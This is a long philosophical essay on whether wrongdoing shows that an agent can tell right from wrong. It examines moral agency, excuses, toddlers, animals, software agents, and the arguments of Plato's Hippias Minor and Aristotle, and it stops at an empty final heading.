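# Does Doing Wrong Show That an Agent Can Tell Right from Wrong?

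## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

On the usual view, a moral agent is one that can act with reference to right and wrong and that others can hold accountable for doing so. Most adults are moral agents, but storms and bacteria are not. They can do harm, but nobody accuses a storm of wrongdoing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil*, moral evils such as murder and lying result from the intentions or negligence of moral agents.

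If only moral agents do wrong, and moral agents can tell right from wrong, then doing wrong shows that an agent can tell right from wrong. Some people go further and claim that anyone who acts immorally, even by accident, has thereby sorted actions into good and bad.

Blame and punishment both depend on whether doing wrong shows that an agent can tell right from wrong. Erin Kelly's *What Is an Excuse?* (2018) describes legal insanity as an inability, at the time of the crime, to distinguish right from wrong. If a wrong act proved that the person had this ability, the insanity defence would always fail, and so would the legal presumption that young children lack the ability. Conduct alone would also settle who counts as a moral agent, a question that Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Agent*, a short teaching definition, leaves open for corporations, robots, dolphins and elephants.

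### Four versions

The claim in its ordinary form runs together at least four others, which differ a good deal in strength.

1. *The universal claim:* every wrong act involves a moral categorisation. That is, the agent sorts the action as right or wrong, good or bad, whether or not the sorting is correct.
2. *The deliberate claim:* every wrong that an agent does on purpose involves a moral categorisation.
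3. *The capacity claim:* whoever can do wrong can tell right from wrong.
4. *The evidence claim:* wrongdoing makes it more likely that the agent can tell right from wrong.

The universal claim entails the deliberate claim, because deliberate wrongs are among the wrongs people do. It does not entail the capacity claim, because an agent might sort every action she performs as right or wrong and get nearly all of them backwards. The capacity claim does not entail the universal claim either, since a person with an excellent sense of right and wrong may do harm when she is not using it.

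The evidence claim can be written as P(D | W) > P(D), where W is "the agent did something wrong" and D is "the agent can tell right from wrong". In other words, learning that an agent did something wrong raises the probability that the agent can tell right from wrong. A single wrongdoer who cannot tell right from wrong would refute the capacity claim but not the evidence claim. If the capacity claim is true, P(D | W) is 1, so the evidence claim also holds for any observer who was not already certain of D.

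Deliberate wrongdoing is doing on purpose something that is wrong, whether or not the agent sees it as wrong. Accidental wrongdoing is doing wrong without meaning to, through a slip, inattention, ignorance of fact or a mistaken moral belief. The two overlap. An official who carries out a cruel sentence in the sincere belief that justice demands it means to carry it out but does not mean to do wrong. Defining deliberate wrongdoing as "doing what one knows to be wrong" would exclude this official, and would make it true by definition that deliberate wrongdoing shows an agent can tell right from wrong.

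### The act and the agent

In all four versions, a wrong act is one that breaks a moral requirement, whatever the agent thought or could understand. Kelly defends a separation of this kind. In her account, whether an act is wrong depends on what a morally motivated person would do, while a different standard, one of fairness, governs whether the agent deserves blame. She finds it morally suspect to tell victims that they suffered no wrong on the grounds that the person who hurt them could not have done better. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, is similar in that a court compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonably prudent person, and neither good intentions nor limited abilities remove the duty to compensate. Someone who heroically saves a life may still owe compensation for property she damaged on the way.

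The separation has limits. Kelly applies moral requirements only to people who are at least minimally rational, which means they respond to reasons of some sort, even if only selfish ones. Her argument therefore does not show that very small children do wrong. Some philosophers would also reconnect the two judgements. Mason (2019), in *Ways to Be Blameworthy*, argues that rightness and wrongness must connect to responsibility. For Mason, the central way of acting wrongly is to fail to try hard enough to do well by morality, and trying involves understanding morality. A defender of the capacity claim could use this account to support it, but only for this kind of wrong, since Mason recognises two others.

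Aristotle saw that what an act shows about the agent depends on how the act came about. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that a person can steal without being a thief, and that someone who commits adultery out of passion, without deliberate choice, acts unjustly but is not thereby an unjust person. He holds that harming another by choice does show that the agent is unjust, and that mistakes people make because of ignorance are excusable.

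Modern writers on blame also distinguish excuses from exemptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. His excuse covers only the explosion and gives no reason to doubt that he is a responsible person in general. An exempt agent is not responsible in this general sense. Others cannot reasonably demand better of him, perhaps because he is a young child or has no moral sense at all. So someone with an excuse may be perfectly able to tell right from wrong, while agents are often exempt because they cannot. Many philosophers hold that an agent is blameworthy only if he is morally competent, meaning able to recognise and respond to moral considerations. Attributionists reject this condition because they think an act can reveal objectionable attitudes, and merit blame,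 even if the agent could not have seen that it was wrong.

The same distinction separates "immoral" from "amoral." An immoral act is a wrong one, but how much the word implies about an immoral person's mind is disputed. An amoral agent is one to whom moral distinctions mean nothing, either because the agent cannot grasp moral reasons or because those reasons do not move the agent. Kelly describes people of both kinds, and only the first kind lacks discernment. An agent who gives morality no weight may still know exactly what it requires, just as someone with no religious commitment can learn exactly which foods are kosher and eat whatever he likes.

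### Having an ability and using it

Aristotle says in Book 7 of the same work that "know" has two senses, since a person may have knowledge without using it or may be using it. He thinks it would be strange for someone to do what he should not while using the knowledge that he should not, but not strange if he merely has that knowledge. He compares people in the grip of anger or desire to people who are asleep, mad or drunk. They can still recite the right words, but as actors do on a stage.

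The capacity claim involves a power to do wrong and a power to tell right from wrong, and each can be understood in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she has no opportunity. Similarly, someone in a panic can have the general ability to tell right from wrong but be unable to use it at that moment. The entry also includes the philosopher Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, but nobody can do it at will, which would take an intentional ability. In the simple sense, everyone who has ever done wrong can do wrong, so the capacity claim covers them all. If "can do wrong" means being able to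 pick out wrong actions and perform them at will, the claim covers far fewer people and is much easier to believe.

There is another reason to be cautious about inferring discernment from the power to do wrong. That entry reserves "ability" for powers to act, so speaking French is an ability and understanding French is a different kind of power. Doing wrong is like speaking, and discernment is like understanding. A tourist with a phrasebook can say a correct French sentence without understanding it.

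Philosophers disagree about which of these matters for blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* opens with the question of whether a blameworthy agent must be aware that her conduct is wrong, or whether a weaker state could be enough, such as merely being able to become aware of what makes it wrong. The weaker test is hard to apply in practice. Kelly doubts that anyone can reliably tell an unexercised capacity from an incapacity, since the same behaviour is missing in both cases.

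### Categorising, discerning, tracking

Moral categorisation is sorting conduct into moral categories, correctly or not. Discernment is the ability to tell right from wrong, which requires sorting correctly often enough. A man who divides all conduct into the honourable and the shameful, but counts mercy as shameful and revenge as honourable, has poor discernment even though he categorises constantly.

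Tracking right and wrong is also different from discerning them. An agent's behaviour tracks right and wrong if it varies with whether an option is right or wrong, whatever the agent thinks about it. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheats lose customers behaves honestly wherever honesty is profitable, but his behaviour doesn't show whether he sees anything wrong with cheating. The thief who knows better can discern right from wrong, but his behaviour doesn't track the difference.

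Small children's behavior may partly track right and wrong before they have firm moral categories. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, filmed 26 families at home for two and a half hours when a child was 14 months old, and most of them again at 19 and 24 months. Mothers stepped in when children hurt others, put themselves in danger or made a mess. They were most insistent about harm to others, using more direct commands and physical restraint and less distraction or compromise. Children also complied most readily and protested least in those situations. Yet they do not seem to reliably distinguish moral violations from other kinds until about their third birthday. Dahl's own explanation is the most likely one, that toddlers learn which prohibitions their mothers will not give up. If so, their compliance tracks right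 and wrong only because their mothers are firm about the right things.

### Five cases

A toddler of eighteen months bites another child. If the bite is wrong, it tests the universal claim, because it is far from obvious that she judged it right or wrong, and the capacity claim, because she can apparently do wrong before she can tell right from wrong. It is harder to say whether the deliberate claim applies. The British Psychological Society reported that Dahl avoids the word "aggression" for infants because it implies an intent to harm that is "difficult or impossible to assess" at that age. The toddler may also make more moral distinctions than her conduct suggests. In *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026) showed children of 12 to 24 months a scene with an aggressor, a victim and, in some versions, a protector. Where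 the children looked suggested that they expected victims and protectors to share equally afterwards. They expected unfairness from aggressors in one experiment and had no clear expectation in the other. But forming expectations about other people's characters falls short of judging whether one's own bite is wrong.

A driver glances at his phone and hits a cyclist, injuring him badly. The driver has an ordinary adult conscience, so his case doesn't threaten the capacity claim. It does bear on the universal claim, because he didn't know he was hitting anyone and so seems to have had no occasion to judge the act right or wrong. A defender may answer that he did wrong earlier, when he picked up the phone, and that this involved some judgement.

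*The persecutor.* An official hunts down heretics because he believes that persecution is a duty. *Ethics Is Hard* (Harman 2019) describes people of this type, who try to act as they should but do wrong because they are mistaken about what that is. The official does sort acts into right and wrong, but he misclassifies this one. His case therefore tests whether the deliberate claim requires only some moral sorting or requires recognising that the act is wrong. It also tests the capacity claim, where the answer may depend on how he judges and behaves in the rest of his life. He might be honest, kind to his neighbours and right on every question except heresy. Or he might resemble JoJo, the dictator's son in a story by the philosopher Susan Wolf, whose upbringing has left him unable to see that torturing his subjects is wrong.

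*The thief.* A woman steals a purse, knowing that theft is wrong. Aristotle distinguishes the person who thinks he should always pursue the pleasure at hand from the person who doesn't think so but pursues it anyway. The thief is the second kind. Later in *Book 7* he writes that "Vice is unconscious of itself," while lack of self-control is not. Her case seems to support the deliberate claim as strongly as any case could, although it leaves open whether she was using her knowledge when she took the purse or merely had it. It is harder to square with the evidence claim, because we know that she knows theft is wrong only from the description of the case. Someone who had never grasped the idea of property could have taken the purse in exactly the same way.

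*The vandal.* A young man smashes a memorial because doing so is wrong. He would have left it alone if smashing it had been permissible. The deliberate claim is strongest here because he acts on his moral judgement, whereas the thief acted despite hers. His case also bears on the capacity claim, since a person who chooses acts for their wrongness needs some way of picking them out. It is less clear how reliable that way has to be. A vandal with odd enough ideas about what is sacred might destroy only rubbish that nobody wanted, in which case he would be categorising acts as wrong without discerning whether they are.

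## Whether the word "immoral" already implies discernment

One argument for the capacity claim requires no study of how anybody behaves. It goes like this:

1. Only moral agents can act immorally.
2. A moral agent can, by definition, tell right from wrong.
3. So whoever acts immorally can tell right from wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If both premises are true, and "acting immorally" means the same as "doing wrong", then the capacity claim is also true. The biting toddler and JoJo would then not be counterexamples, because each either can tell right from wrong or did nothing wrong.

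### What a moral agent has to know

Most definitions of moral agency include some knowledge of right and wrong. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, finds three features in the existing definitions: moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect them to keep to moral standards; and they are responsible for what they do. In his example, a man finds a wallet, weighs moral and other considerations, judges that he should hand it in to the police, and does so. Brey thinks such deliberation requires knowledge of right and wrong. On the standard view, young children, animals, and adults who cannot tell right from wrong are therefore not moral agents.

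Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, explains what knowing right from wrong involves. A moral agent must understand concepts such as "obligatory" and "permissible", and must grasp basic principles, for instance that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done some wrong that warrants it. She must notice the facts that make a rule apply, such as that she is pointing a loaded gun at someone's head. She must apply the rules correctly in paradigm cases, for example by recognizing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person. Himma also requires free choice, which a man lacks if somebody has injected him with a drug that makes him helplessly angry. Himma's formal definition, quoted in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), adds the capacity to deliberate about what one ought to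 do.

Himma requires correct application, so his moral agents must have discernment and not just the ability to categorise. Someone who confidently sorted every act into right and wrong but misjudged murder would fail. The standard is not high, though, and the persecutor could be quite wrong about heretics and still pass because he judges ordinary murder and theft correctly. JoJo probably fails, since he cannot see that torture is wrong. If he does, and only moral agents can act immorally, then JoJo never acts immorally, however many people he tortures, which is odd enough to justify examining the argument more closely.

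Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, also requires moral agents to have some accuracy. They need moral concepts, such as wrongness, and having a concept means roughly being able to use it appropriately and accurately, but they do not need a correct moral theory. Semler warns, however, that moral agency is a "slippery concept". Philosophers have used the term for beings that have moral obligations, beings that are open to praise and blame, and beings that handle moral matters competently, and these may not be the same beings. Competence includes discernment by definition, but if a moral agent is simply a being with moral obligations, showing that every moral agent can tell right from wrong takes a further argument.

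### Whether only moral agents can do wrong

The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan held that a creature unable to form moral principles and apply them in deliberation can do neither right nor wrong. He accepted that young children and animals can harm others but denied that this harm is wrongdoing, as Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) explains in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*

One argument for this view is that a wrong act breaks a moral requirement, and a requirement cannot bind a creature that is unable to follow it. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can" and usually credit it to Kant. If a toddler cannot follow the rule against hurting people, she does not break it when she bites someone, and the bite is a misfortune rather than a wrong act.

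But a child can follow a rule without understanding it. Dahl's study suggests that a toddler can often refrain from hurting others when her mother insists. So "ought implies can" exempts only the child who is unable to stop. To exempt a child who can stop but cannot see why she should, one needs the stronger principle that moral requirements bind only those who can recognise them. Kelly's account conflicts with that principle because it requires only that the agent be minimally rational. On her account, JoJo does wrong when he tortures people, whether or not he can see that it is wrong.

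The philosopher Mark Rowlands questions even the weaker principle. In *Good Dog?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he points out that a smoker who wants a long life ought to give up smoking even if he can't. Rowlands thinks there is a moral "ought" of the same kind. On this view, a dog ought to drag its unconscious companion off a motorway simply because the rescue would be good, whether or not the dog can control its behaviour. But "the smoker ought to stop" may mean only that stopping would be good for him. It would also be good if a storm missed a village, but the storm has no obligation to miss it. Unlike a storm, a dog has motives, but that is not enough to show that it is under a moral requirement.

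### From a wrong act to an immoral agent

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "immoral", which people apply both to acts and to agents. Someone may say that a child's bite was wrong, then that she acted immorally, and finally that she is an immoral agent. Each step seems to restate the one before, but calling the child immoral is partly a judgement about her mind, not just about what she did.

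If "acting immorally" means doing something wrong, whatever the agent understood, then we can often see that someone has acted immorally. But it is an open question whether only moral agents do so, and Kelly's account implies that others do too. If it means doing wrong as a moral agent, in a way that counts against the agent, then only moral agents can act immorally, but we cannot tell from the act alone whether anybody has. The argument seems to work because it is easy to use the first sense when judging the conduct and the second when accepting the premise.

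### Why the argument supplies no evidence

Even if we keep to the demanding sense, and agree that moral agents have discernment, the argument gives us no way to find out whether a particular person can tell right from wrong. A sunburn is by definition a burn that the sun caused, so everybody with a sunburn has been in the sun. But a doctor who sees a patient's red shoulders cannot use the definition to work out where the patient has been, because a sunlamp could have caused the same burn. She has to ask about the sun before she can call it a sunburn. Similarly, an observer has to establish that a wrongdoer can tell right from wrong before saying that he acted immorally in the demanding sense.

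Suppose a hundred agents do the same wrong thing, and thirty of them can tell right from wrong. Acting immorally requires discernment by definition, so at most those thirty acted immorally. The probability that an agent has discernment, given that he acted immorally, is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 if only one of the hundred had acted immorally. But the definition does not help us identify the agents with discernment, because we have observed only that each did something wrong. Given only that, the probability that an agent has discernment, P(D | W), is 0.3.

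The conclusion of a valid argument never goes beyond its premises, but the argument can still be useful if we can learn the premises without first establishing the conclusion. If a club admits only adults, we can learn that Ann is an adult by finding her name on the membership list, without asking her age. There is no such list for immorality, and the nearest thing is somebody else's verdict. If a careful judge tells us that a man acted immorally in the demanding sense, we have good reason to think that he can tell right from wrong, but only because the judge looked into his mind as well as his conduct.

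In everyday life, people use moral words without first considering what the individual they are judging understands. They praise and scold their dogs, and Behdadi (2020) takes this as a sign that some people already see dogs as having some moral agency. The praise and scolding are good evidence of what the owners believe, but much weaker evidence about the dogs. Rowlands, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, notes that the words are useful anyway, because it helps to know whether an unfamiliar dog running towards you is a good or a bad one. The words would be just as useful even if no dog could tell right from wrong.

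### Moral agency without a mind

Some philosophers define moral agency without requiring discernment. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders start from the traditional division between moral evil, such as war and torture, which comes from human agency, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. They think autonomous software has produced cases that fit neither category neatly. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they remove mental states, free will and responsibility from the requirements for moral agency. They count as an agent anything that changes its state in response to a stimulus, can change its state without one, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to describe. They set a moral threshold on those features, and an agent is morally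 good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any of them violates it.

*A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) goes through Floridi's examples. A stone meets none of the three conditions, since it does not respond, act by itself or adapt. A pendulum moves by itself but does not respond or adapt. A thermostat responds and adapts but does nothing by itself. A program that screens job applicants' CVs seems to meet all three.

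If such a program unfairly rejects applicants, it does evil without judging anything to be right or wrong. So if we accept this definition, the universal claim and the capacity claim are both false. Floridi and Sanders also count an agent as evil after one violation, whereas Aristotle thought that a person could steal without being a thief. But their sense of "evil" implies nothing about the agent's mind. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that Floridi and Sanders hold an agent accountable for any morally significant effect it is the source of, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states, such as beliefs and intentions.

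Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri object that a hiring program can make morally important decisions without understanding justice or harm, and that playing a moral role does not make something a moral agent. Semler calls the account highly revisionary. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they are about how to use a term. The two sides can agree about everything the program does, and that it understands nothing, and still disagree about whether to call it a moral agent. Nobody can refute the capacity claim simply by adopting Floridi and Sanders's definition, or prove it by adopting Himma's.

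Some reasons for choosing a definition are still better than others. Brey asks whether a concept brings out important features of things without obscuring others. He discusses a view on which a speed bump is a moral agent and a pothole is not, because designers intended the speed bump to enforce a rule. Brey agrees that technology shapes how people behave, but he thinks that calling it a moral agent hides important differences between people and things. His test also counts against calling both the CV program and the purse thief evil, because the word would hide the fact that only the thief knew better.

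### Animals, small children and degrees of moral agency

Animals are a harder case than software because they have motives. Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, distinguishes moral agents, who are responsible for what they do, from moral subjects, who at least sometimes act on moral considerations. To show that someone can act on a motive without deserving praise for it, he imagines that his wife has hypnotised him, so that whenever she says "Rosebud" he longs to mop the floor and does so.

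Rowlands also thinks that an emotion can have moral content even if the creature that feels it makes no moral judgement. For example, Smith's indignation at being snubbed by Jones is appropriate only if Jones was wrong to snub him, but Smith need not be able to think that Jones was wrong. Animals could feel compassion or malice in this way. Rowlands argues only that this is possible, and says that whether elephants or dogs really have such motives is an empirical question.

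If Rowlands is right, an animal can do something bad from a bad motive without understanding why it is bad. A defender of the capacity claim could answer that the animal has a simple form of discernment. According to Simoneau-Gilbert, Rowlands requires a moral subject to have a mechanism that makes it reliably sensitive to what is good or bad in a situation. This is a fair answer, but a malicious bite would not by itself show that a dog has this mechanism, because a dog that bit out of fear would leave the same wound.

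In *Moral Agency*, Nailer (2022) distinguishes two kinds of moral agency. Basic moral agents can act from good or ill will, which requires desires about other people's mental states but no beliefs about what is right. Flexible moral agents also have beliefs about which actions are desirable, and can use them to guide and justify what they do. Drawing on research in child development, Nailer tentatively concludes that basic moral agency begins at about 18 months and flexible moral agency no earlier than about three and a half years. So an 18-month-old who bites because she wants another child to feel pain might be a moral agent. She might even deserve blame, in the mild sense of a negative attitude towards her, without any idea that biting is wrong. If Nailer is right, not every moral agent can tell right from wrong.

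Simoneau-Gilbert treats moral agency as a matter of degree that involves several capacities. In her view, many animals can feel another's distress and recognise that somebody caused it on purpose. This gives them access to what makes the act wrong, though not necessarily any concept of wrongness. One of her main arguments is that nobody can say when a child becomes a moral agent. A three-year-old may grasp some differences between moral rules and conventions but miss others.

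The argument does not prove that there is no distinction. Some children are tall, even though nobody can say exactly when a child becomes tall. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, keeps the distinction between agents and moral agents, and suggests that dogs playing in a park may be agents of some sort without being moral agents. Still, gradual development makes it hard to infer from a single wrong act that the agent has discernment without qualification. At most, the act might show that the agent has some discernment.

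A gradual view also suggests a narrower version of the capacity claim, that a child can be guilty of a particular kind of wrong only if she can understand that kind of wrong. Simoneau-Gilbert cites the philosopher Paul Shapiro, who would hold a four-year-old responsible for hitting his sister but not for calling attention to a disabled person in the street, if nobody could expect him to grasp that this might hurt the person's feelings. The narrower claim is easier to believe than the original and fits the way many parents treat their children. But it has the same weakness as a source of evidence, because we must find out which of the boy's acts he understands before we can know which to count against him.

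### Whether a moral agent must be able to do wrong

The capacity claim concerns agents who can do wrong. Some people also accept a converse, that only an agent who can do wrong is a moral agent. Their usual reason is that good conduct deserves no credit if the agent could not have behaved badly. Many theists explain why God permits evil in a similar way, holding that creatures who are free to do moral good must also be free to do moral evil.

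A perfectly good God is a difficulty for this view. In much traditional theology, God knows what is right and cannot do wrong. If every moral agent must be able to do wrong, God is not a moral agent, and it is hard to see how God's goodness could be moral goodness.

The answer depends partly on what "cannot" means. A woman who could never bring herself to torture a cat has the strength and opportunity to do it, but her character rules it out. Few people would conclude that her kindness to cats is not moral. If God similarly has the power to break a promise but a nature that makes it certain that God never will, then God can do wrong in one sense and cannot in another. The converse is believable only if it requires no more than the power to do wrong. A critic may reply that the woman formed her character through choices that could have gone the other way, whereas God never had a worse character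 to avoid. That difference may make her more admirable, but it doesn't give us reason to doubt that God can tell right from wrong.

Kant discusses a similar case in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In his account, a holy will necessarily wills what the moral law requires. It has no contrary inclinations to overcome, so the word "ought" does not apply to it. Human beings experience morality as commands because they can be tempted to do something else. A holy will is not a moral agent if the term means a being with duties, but it is a perfect example if the term means a being that acts with reference to right and wrong. Himma's conditions do not include the power to do wrong. They do include free choice, but at minimum this requires only that the agent directly cause its own behaviour, which a holy will could do.

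Whichever definition we choose, a holy will can tell right from wrong, so discernment does not depend on being able to do wrong. This is consistent with the capacity claim, which covers only agents who can do wrong, but it means we cannot infer that an agent lacks discernment because it cannot do wrong. Neither a storm nor a holy will can do wrong, the storm because it understands nothing and the holy will despite understanding morality perfectly.

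## Plato's argument that erring reliably takes knowledge

The definition of a moral agent could not show that a particular wrongdoer can tell right from wrong, but the way a person goes wrong may be better evidence. An archer who misses the target every time she wants to miss probably knows where the target is. Plato's *Hippias Minor*, in Harold North Fowler's 1926 translation, develops this idea into an argument about morality. Socrates is talking to Hippias, a sophist, or paid teacher, who has just lectured on Homer. Hippias thinks that Homer made Achilles simple and truthful and Odysseus a wily liar, and that truthful people and liars are opposites. Socrates tries to show that the truthful person and the liar are the same person.

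### Three times seven hundred

Socrates begins by asking what liars are like. Hippias says that they are intelligent, know what they are doing and have great power to deceive. Socrates explains that having power means being able to do what you wish when you wish, unless illness or a similar obstacle prevents you. For example, Hippias has the power to write Socrates's name. They agree that a man who is ignorant and has no power to tell falsehoods is not a liar.

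Hippias is proud of his arithmetic, so Socrates asks him to imagine that somebody wants to know what three times seven hundred is. Hippias could give the true answer faster and better than anyone. He could also give a false answer every time, if he wanted to lie. An ignorant man who wanted to lie would often say 2,100 by accident. The argument is roughly this:

1. A liar about numbers can give false answers whenever he wants to.
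2. Only someone who knows the right answers can do that.
3. Anyone who knows the right answers can also give true answers whenever he wants to.
4. So the person with the power to lie about numbers is the person with the power to tell the truth about them.

This means only that good mathematicians are the people best able to lie about numbers, not that they do lie or that everyone who says something false about numbers is good at arithmetic. Weiss (1981), in *Ο 'Αγαθός As ΌΔυνατός in the Hippias Minor* (the Greek means "the good man as the able man"), argues that "false man" is shorthand in the dialogue for a man skilled at lying. Unskilled people can lie too, but they cannot count on succeeding. On her reading, Socrates treats an actual lie only as a sign that the speaker may have the skill. A boy who says that three times seven hundred is 2,400 may be lying or may have multiplied badly.

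The second premise is also weaker than it looks. A man who knew no arithmetic could answer "four" to every sum and nearly always be wrong, because each sum has one right answer and many wrong ones. The more wrong answers a question has, the easier it is to keep missing the truth by luck. But this man could not tell the truth about one sum and lie about the next, as Hippias could.

Regular errors are not always under the speaker's control either. Someone who believes that three times seven is twenty-four will say that three times 700 is 2,400 whenever he tries to tell the truth. If he tried to lie, he would avoid 2,400 and might give the correct answer, 2,100, by accident. A persecutor who sincerely believes that heretics deserve punishment also errs regularly, but this doesn't show that he secretly knows better.

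### From arithmetic to justice

Socrates repeats the argument for geometry and astronomy, then challenges Hippias to find an exception among all the arts he has mastered. Hippias has many skills, and once went to Olympia wearing only things he had made himself, including his ring, sandals, cloak and tunic, but he cannot think of an exception.

Hippias goes back to Homer instead. Achilles says false things, such as that he will sail home in the morning, but Hippias insists that only Odysseus does so deliberately. Socrates replies that this would make Odysseus the better man. Hippias objects that the law is much harsher on people who do wrong voluntarily, and that we have good reason to forgive those who do it unwittingly.

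Socrates admits that he keeps changing his mind about this, and offers more examples. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who cannot go any faster. A wrestler who lets his opponent throw him is better than one who cannot help being thrown. Anyone would rather have feet that limp only when he chooses than feet that always limp. A doctor who harms patients' bodies on purpose knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake. Hippias accepts all of these examples, but when Socrates asks about our own minds, Hippias says it would be terrible if voluntary wrongdoers were better than involuntary ones.

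Socrates then gives his final argument:

1. Justice is a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both.
2. So the more powerful and wiser soul is more just, and it is the better soul.
3. The better soul is more able to do both good and shameful things. When it does wrong, it does so voluntarily, through power and skill, whereas the bad soul does wrong involuntarily.
4. A good man is one who has a good soul.
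5. So a man who does wrong voluntarily, if there is such a man, is a good man.

In Fowler's translation, the man who voluntarily does unjust things, "if there be such a man, would be no other than the good man." Benjamin Jowett's translation also has "if there be such a man," but phrases the sentence as a question. Hippias says he cannot agree. Socrates says he cannot agree with himself either, but that the conclusion seems to follow.

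This conclusion goes further than the capacity claim, because it makes the voluntary wrongdoer a good person and not just someone who can tell right from wrong. But it covers far fewer people, since the toddler who bites and the driver who looks at his phone do not do wrong through power and skill. Hannan (2021), in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*, compares this argument with a passage in Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates wishes that the majority could do the greatest evils, because then they could also do the greatest good. He says that they actually act haphazardly, so he does not think that doing harm is generally a sign of wisdom.

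### Being good at something and being good

Many readers think the argument depends on confusing two senses of "good". A runner who loses on purpose may be a good runner, but if she took a bribe to lose, few of us would call her a good person. The confusion is harder to spot in Greek. Sarah Ruden, in a note to her translation of the *Hippias Minor*, says that *agathos*, the word usually translated as "good", more often meant noble, brave or skilful in Plato's time. She translates it as "excellent" and thinks ordinary English translations hide that Plato "pulls a fast one".

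Weiss denies that there is any trick. She says that by the time he reaches the last argument, Socrates has told us that the good man is good at justice. She also points out that Socrates is ranking people, not actions. His conclusion that the voluntary wrongdoer is better than the involuntary one does not imply that it is better to do wrong voluntarily.

*Being Good at Being Bad* (2022), a chapter on the dialogue, defends the more general principle that in any activity that can go well or badly, people who break its norms on purpose are better at it than people who break them by accident. This applies to justice as much as to archery. On this reading, having a power, rather than using it, matters most in Socrates's ethics.

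If these defences work, the argument's success depends on the premise that justice is a power or a kind of knowledge, which Hippias accepts without discussion. Suppose one judge can always tell which verdict is just but sells her verdicts to the highest bidder, while her colleague is honest but sometimes gets cases wrong. If justice is the ability to reach just verdicts, the corrupt judge is the more just of the two. It is more natural to say that she knows what justice requires but is not a just person. Even if Socrates is wrong to call such a person good, he may still be right that she has knowledge, which is all the capacity claim needs.

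### Powers that work both ways

In Book 9 of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle explains why the same knowledge can produce opposite results. He says that something hot can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease. This is because a science consists in an account of something, and the same account explains both the thing and its absence. A doctor who understands health therefore understands disease as the lack of it. But medicine is about health by its own nature, and about disease only indirectly.

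Philosophers now call powers of this kind two-way powers. A few chapters later in the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argues that such a power cannot determine how its owner will use it. When something hot meets something it can heat, it has to heat it. If medical knowledge worked like that, a doctor who met a patient would have to make him well and ill at the same time, which is impossible. Something else must determine which he does, and Aristotle says it is "desire or will."

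A doctor who knows what dose of a drug will cure a patient can also work out what dose will kill him, and which she gives depends on what she wants. If moral knowledge is similar, someone who uses it to do wrong has the same understanding as someone who uses it to do right. He could not understand wrong without understanding right, because on Aristotle's account he would understand wrong as the absence of right. That would be a good reason to believe the capacity claim, at least about people who use moral knowledge to do wrong.

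We cannot tell from a death alone whether anyone used medical knowledge to cause it. A poisonous mushroom can kill a man although it knows nothing and could not have cured him. A child who tips a bottle of pills into her grandfather's tea may kill him as surely as a doctor could. Aristotle makes a related point when he says that anyone who can do a thing well can do it, but not everyone who can do it can do it well. To infer that a poisoner knew medicine, we would need further evidence, such as her choice of a dose that imitated the patient's existing illness.

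### Aristotle's objections

Aristotle did not think these two-way powers proved Socrates right. In Book 5 of the *Metaphysics*, he calls the argument of the *Hippias Minor* misleading. He says a false man is someone who readily tells falsehoods and is fond of telling them for their own sake, not someone who is simply able to deceive. On this definition, Hippias's ability to lie about any sum does not make him a liar.

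Aristotle also rejects the inference from limping to morality. The man who limps on purpose seems better off than the lame man only because he is pretending and his legs are sound. If he had made himself lame on purpose, he would presumably be worse, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of moral character. A king who chooses to be cruel differs from a kind actor playing a cruel king because the king's cruelty is real.

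Weiss replies that Aristotle misses what "false" means in the dialogue and confuses two of its arguments. She may well be right about the text. But Aristotle's distinction between what people can do and what they are inclined to do is still a good one, and we usually judge people's characters by their inclinations.

Aristotle draws the contrast more generally in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, writing that "in art he who errs willingly is preferable," but in practical wisdom and the virtues he is worse. Practical wisdom is the reasoned ability to act well with regard to what is good and bad for human beings. Making something has an end beyond the making, such as a house, whereas good action is its own end. A builder who deliberately puts up a crooked wall may be as skilled as ever, but a person who deliberately acts badly has failed at what practical wisdom is for. Hannan explains that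 Aristotle draws a similar contrast in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where he argues that virtue is not knowledge because people can deliberately misuse knowledge but not virtue.

This shows that the corrupt judge lacks practical wisdom, but not that she is unable to recognise a just verdict. Another of Aristotle's remarks in Book 6 is more troubling for the capacity claim. He says that pleasure and pain distort our judgements about what to do, though not about the angles of a triangle, and that someone ruined by them no longer sees what he ought to aim at. A mathematician could lie about sums for forty years and still know the answers, but a man who cheats his customers for that long may stop seeing anything wrong with it. Aristotle gives little argument for his claim, but it is plausible about some people. If he is right, a long history of deliberate wrongdoing may sometimes be evidence that a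 person has become worse at telling right from wrong.

### Whether anyone does wrong willingly

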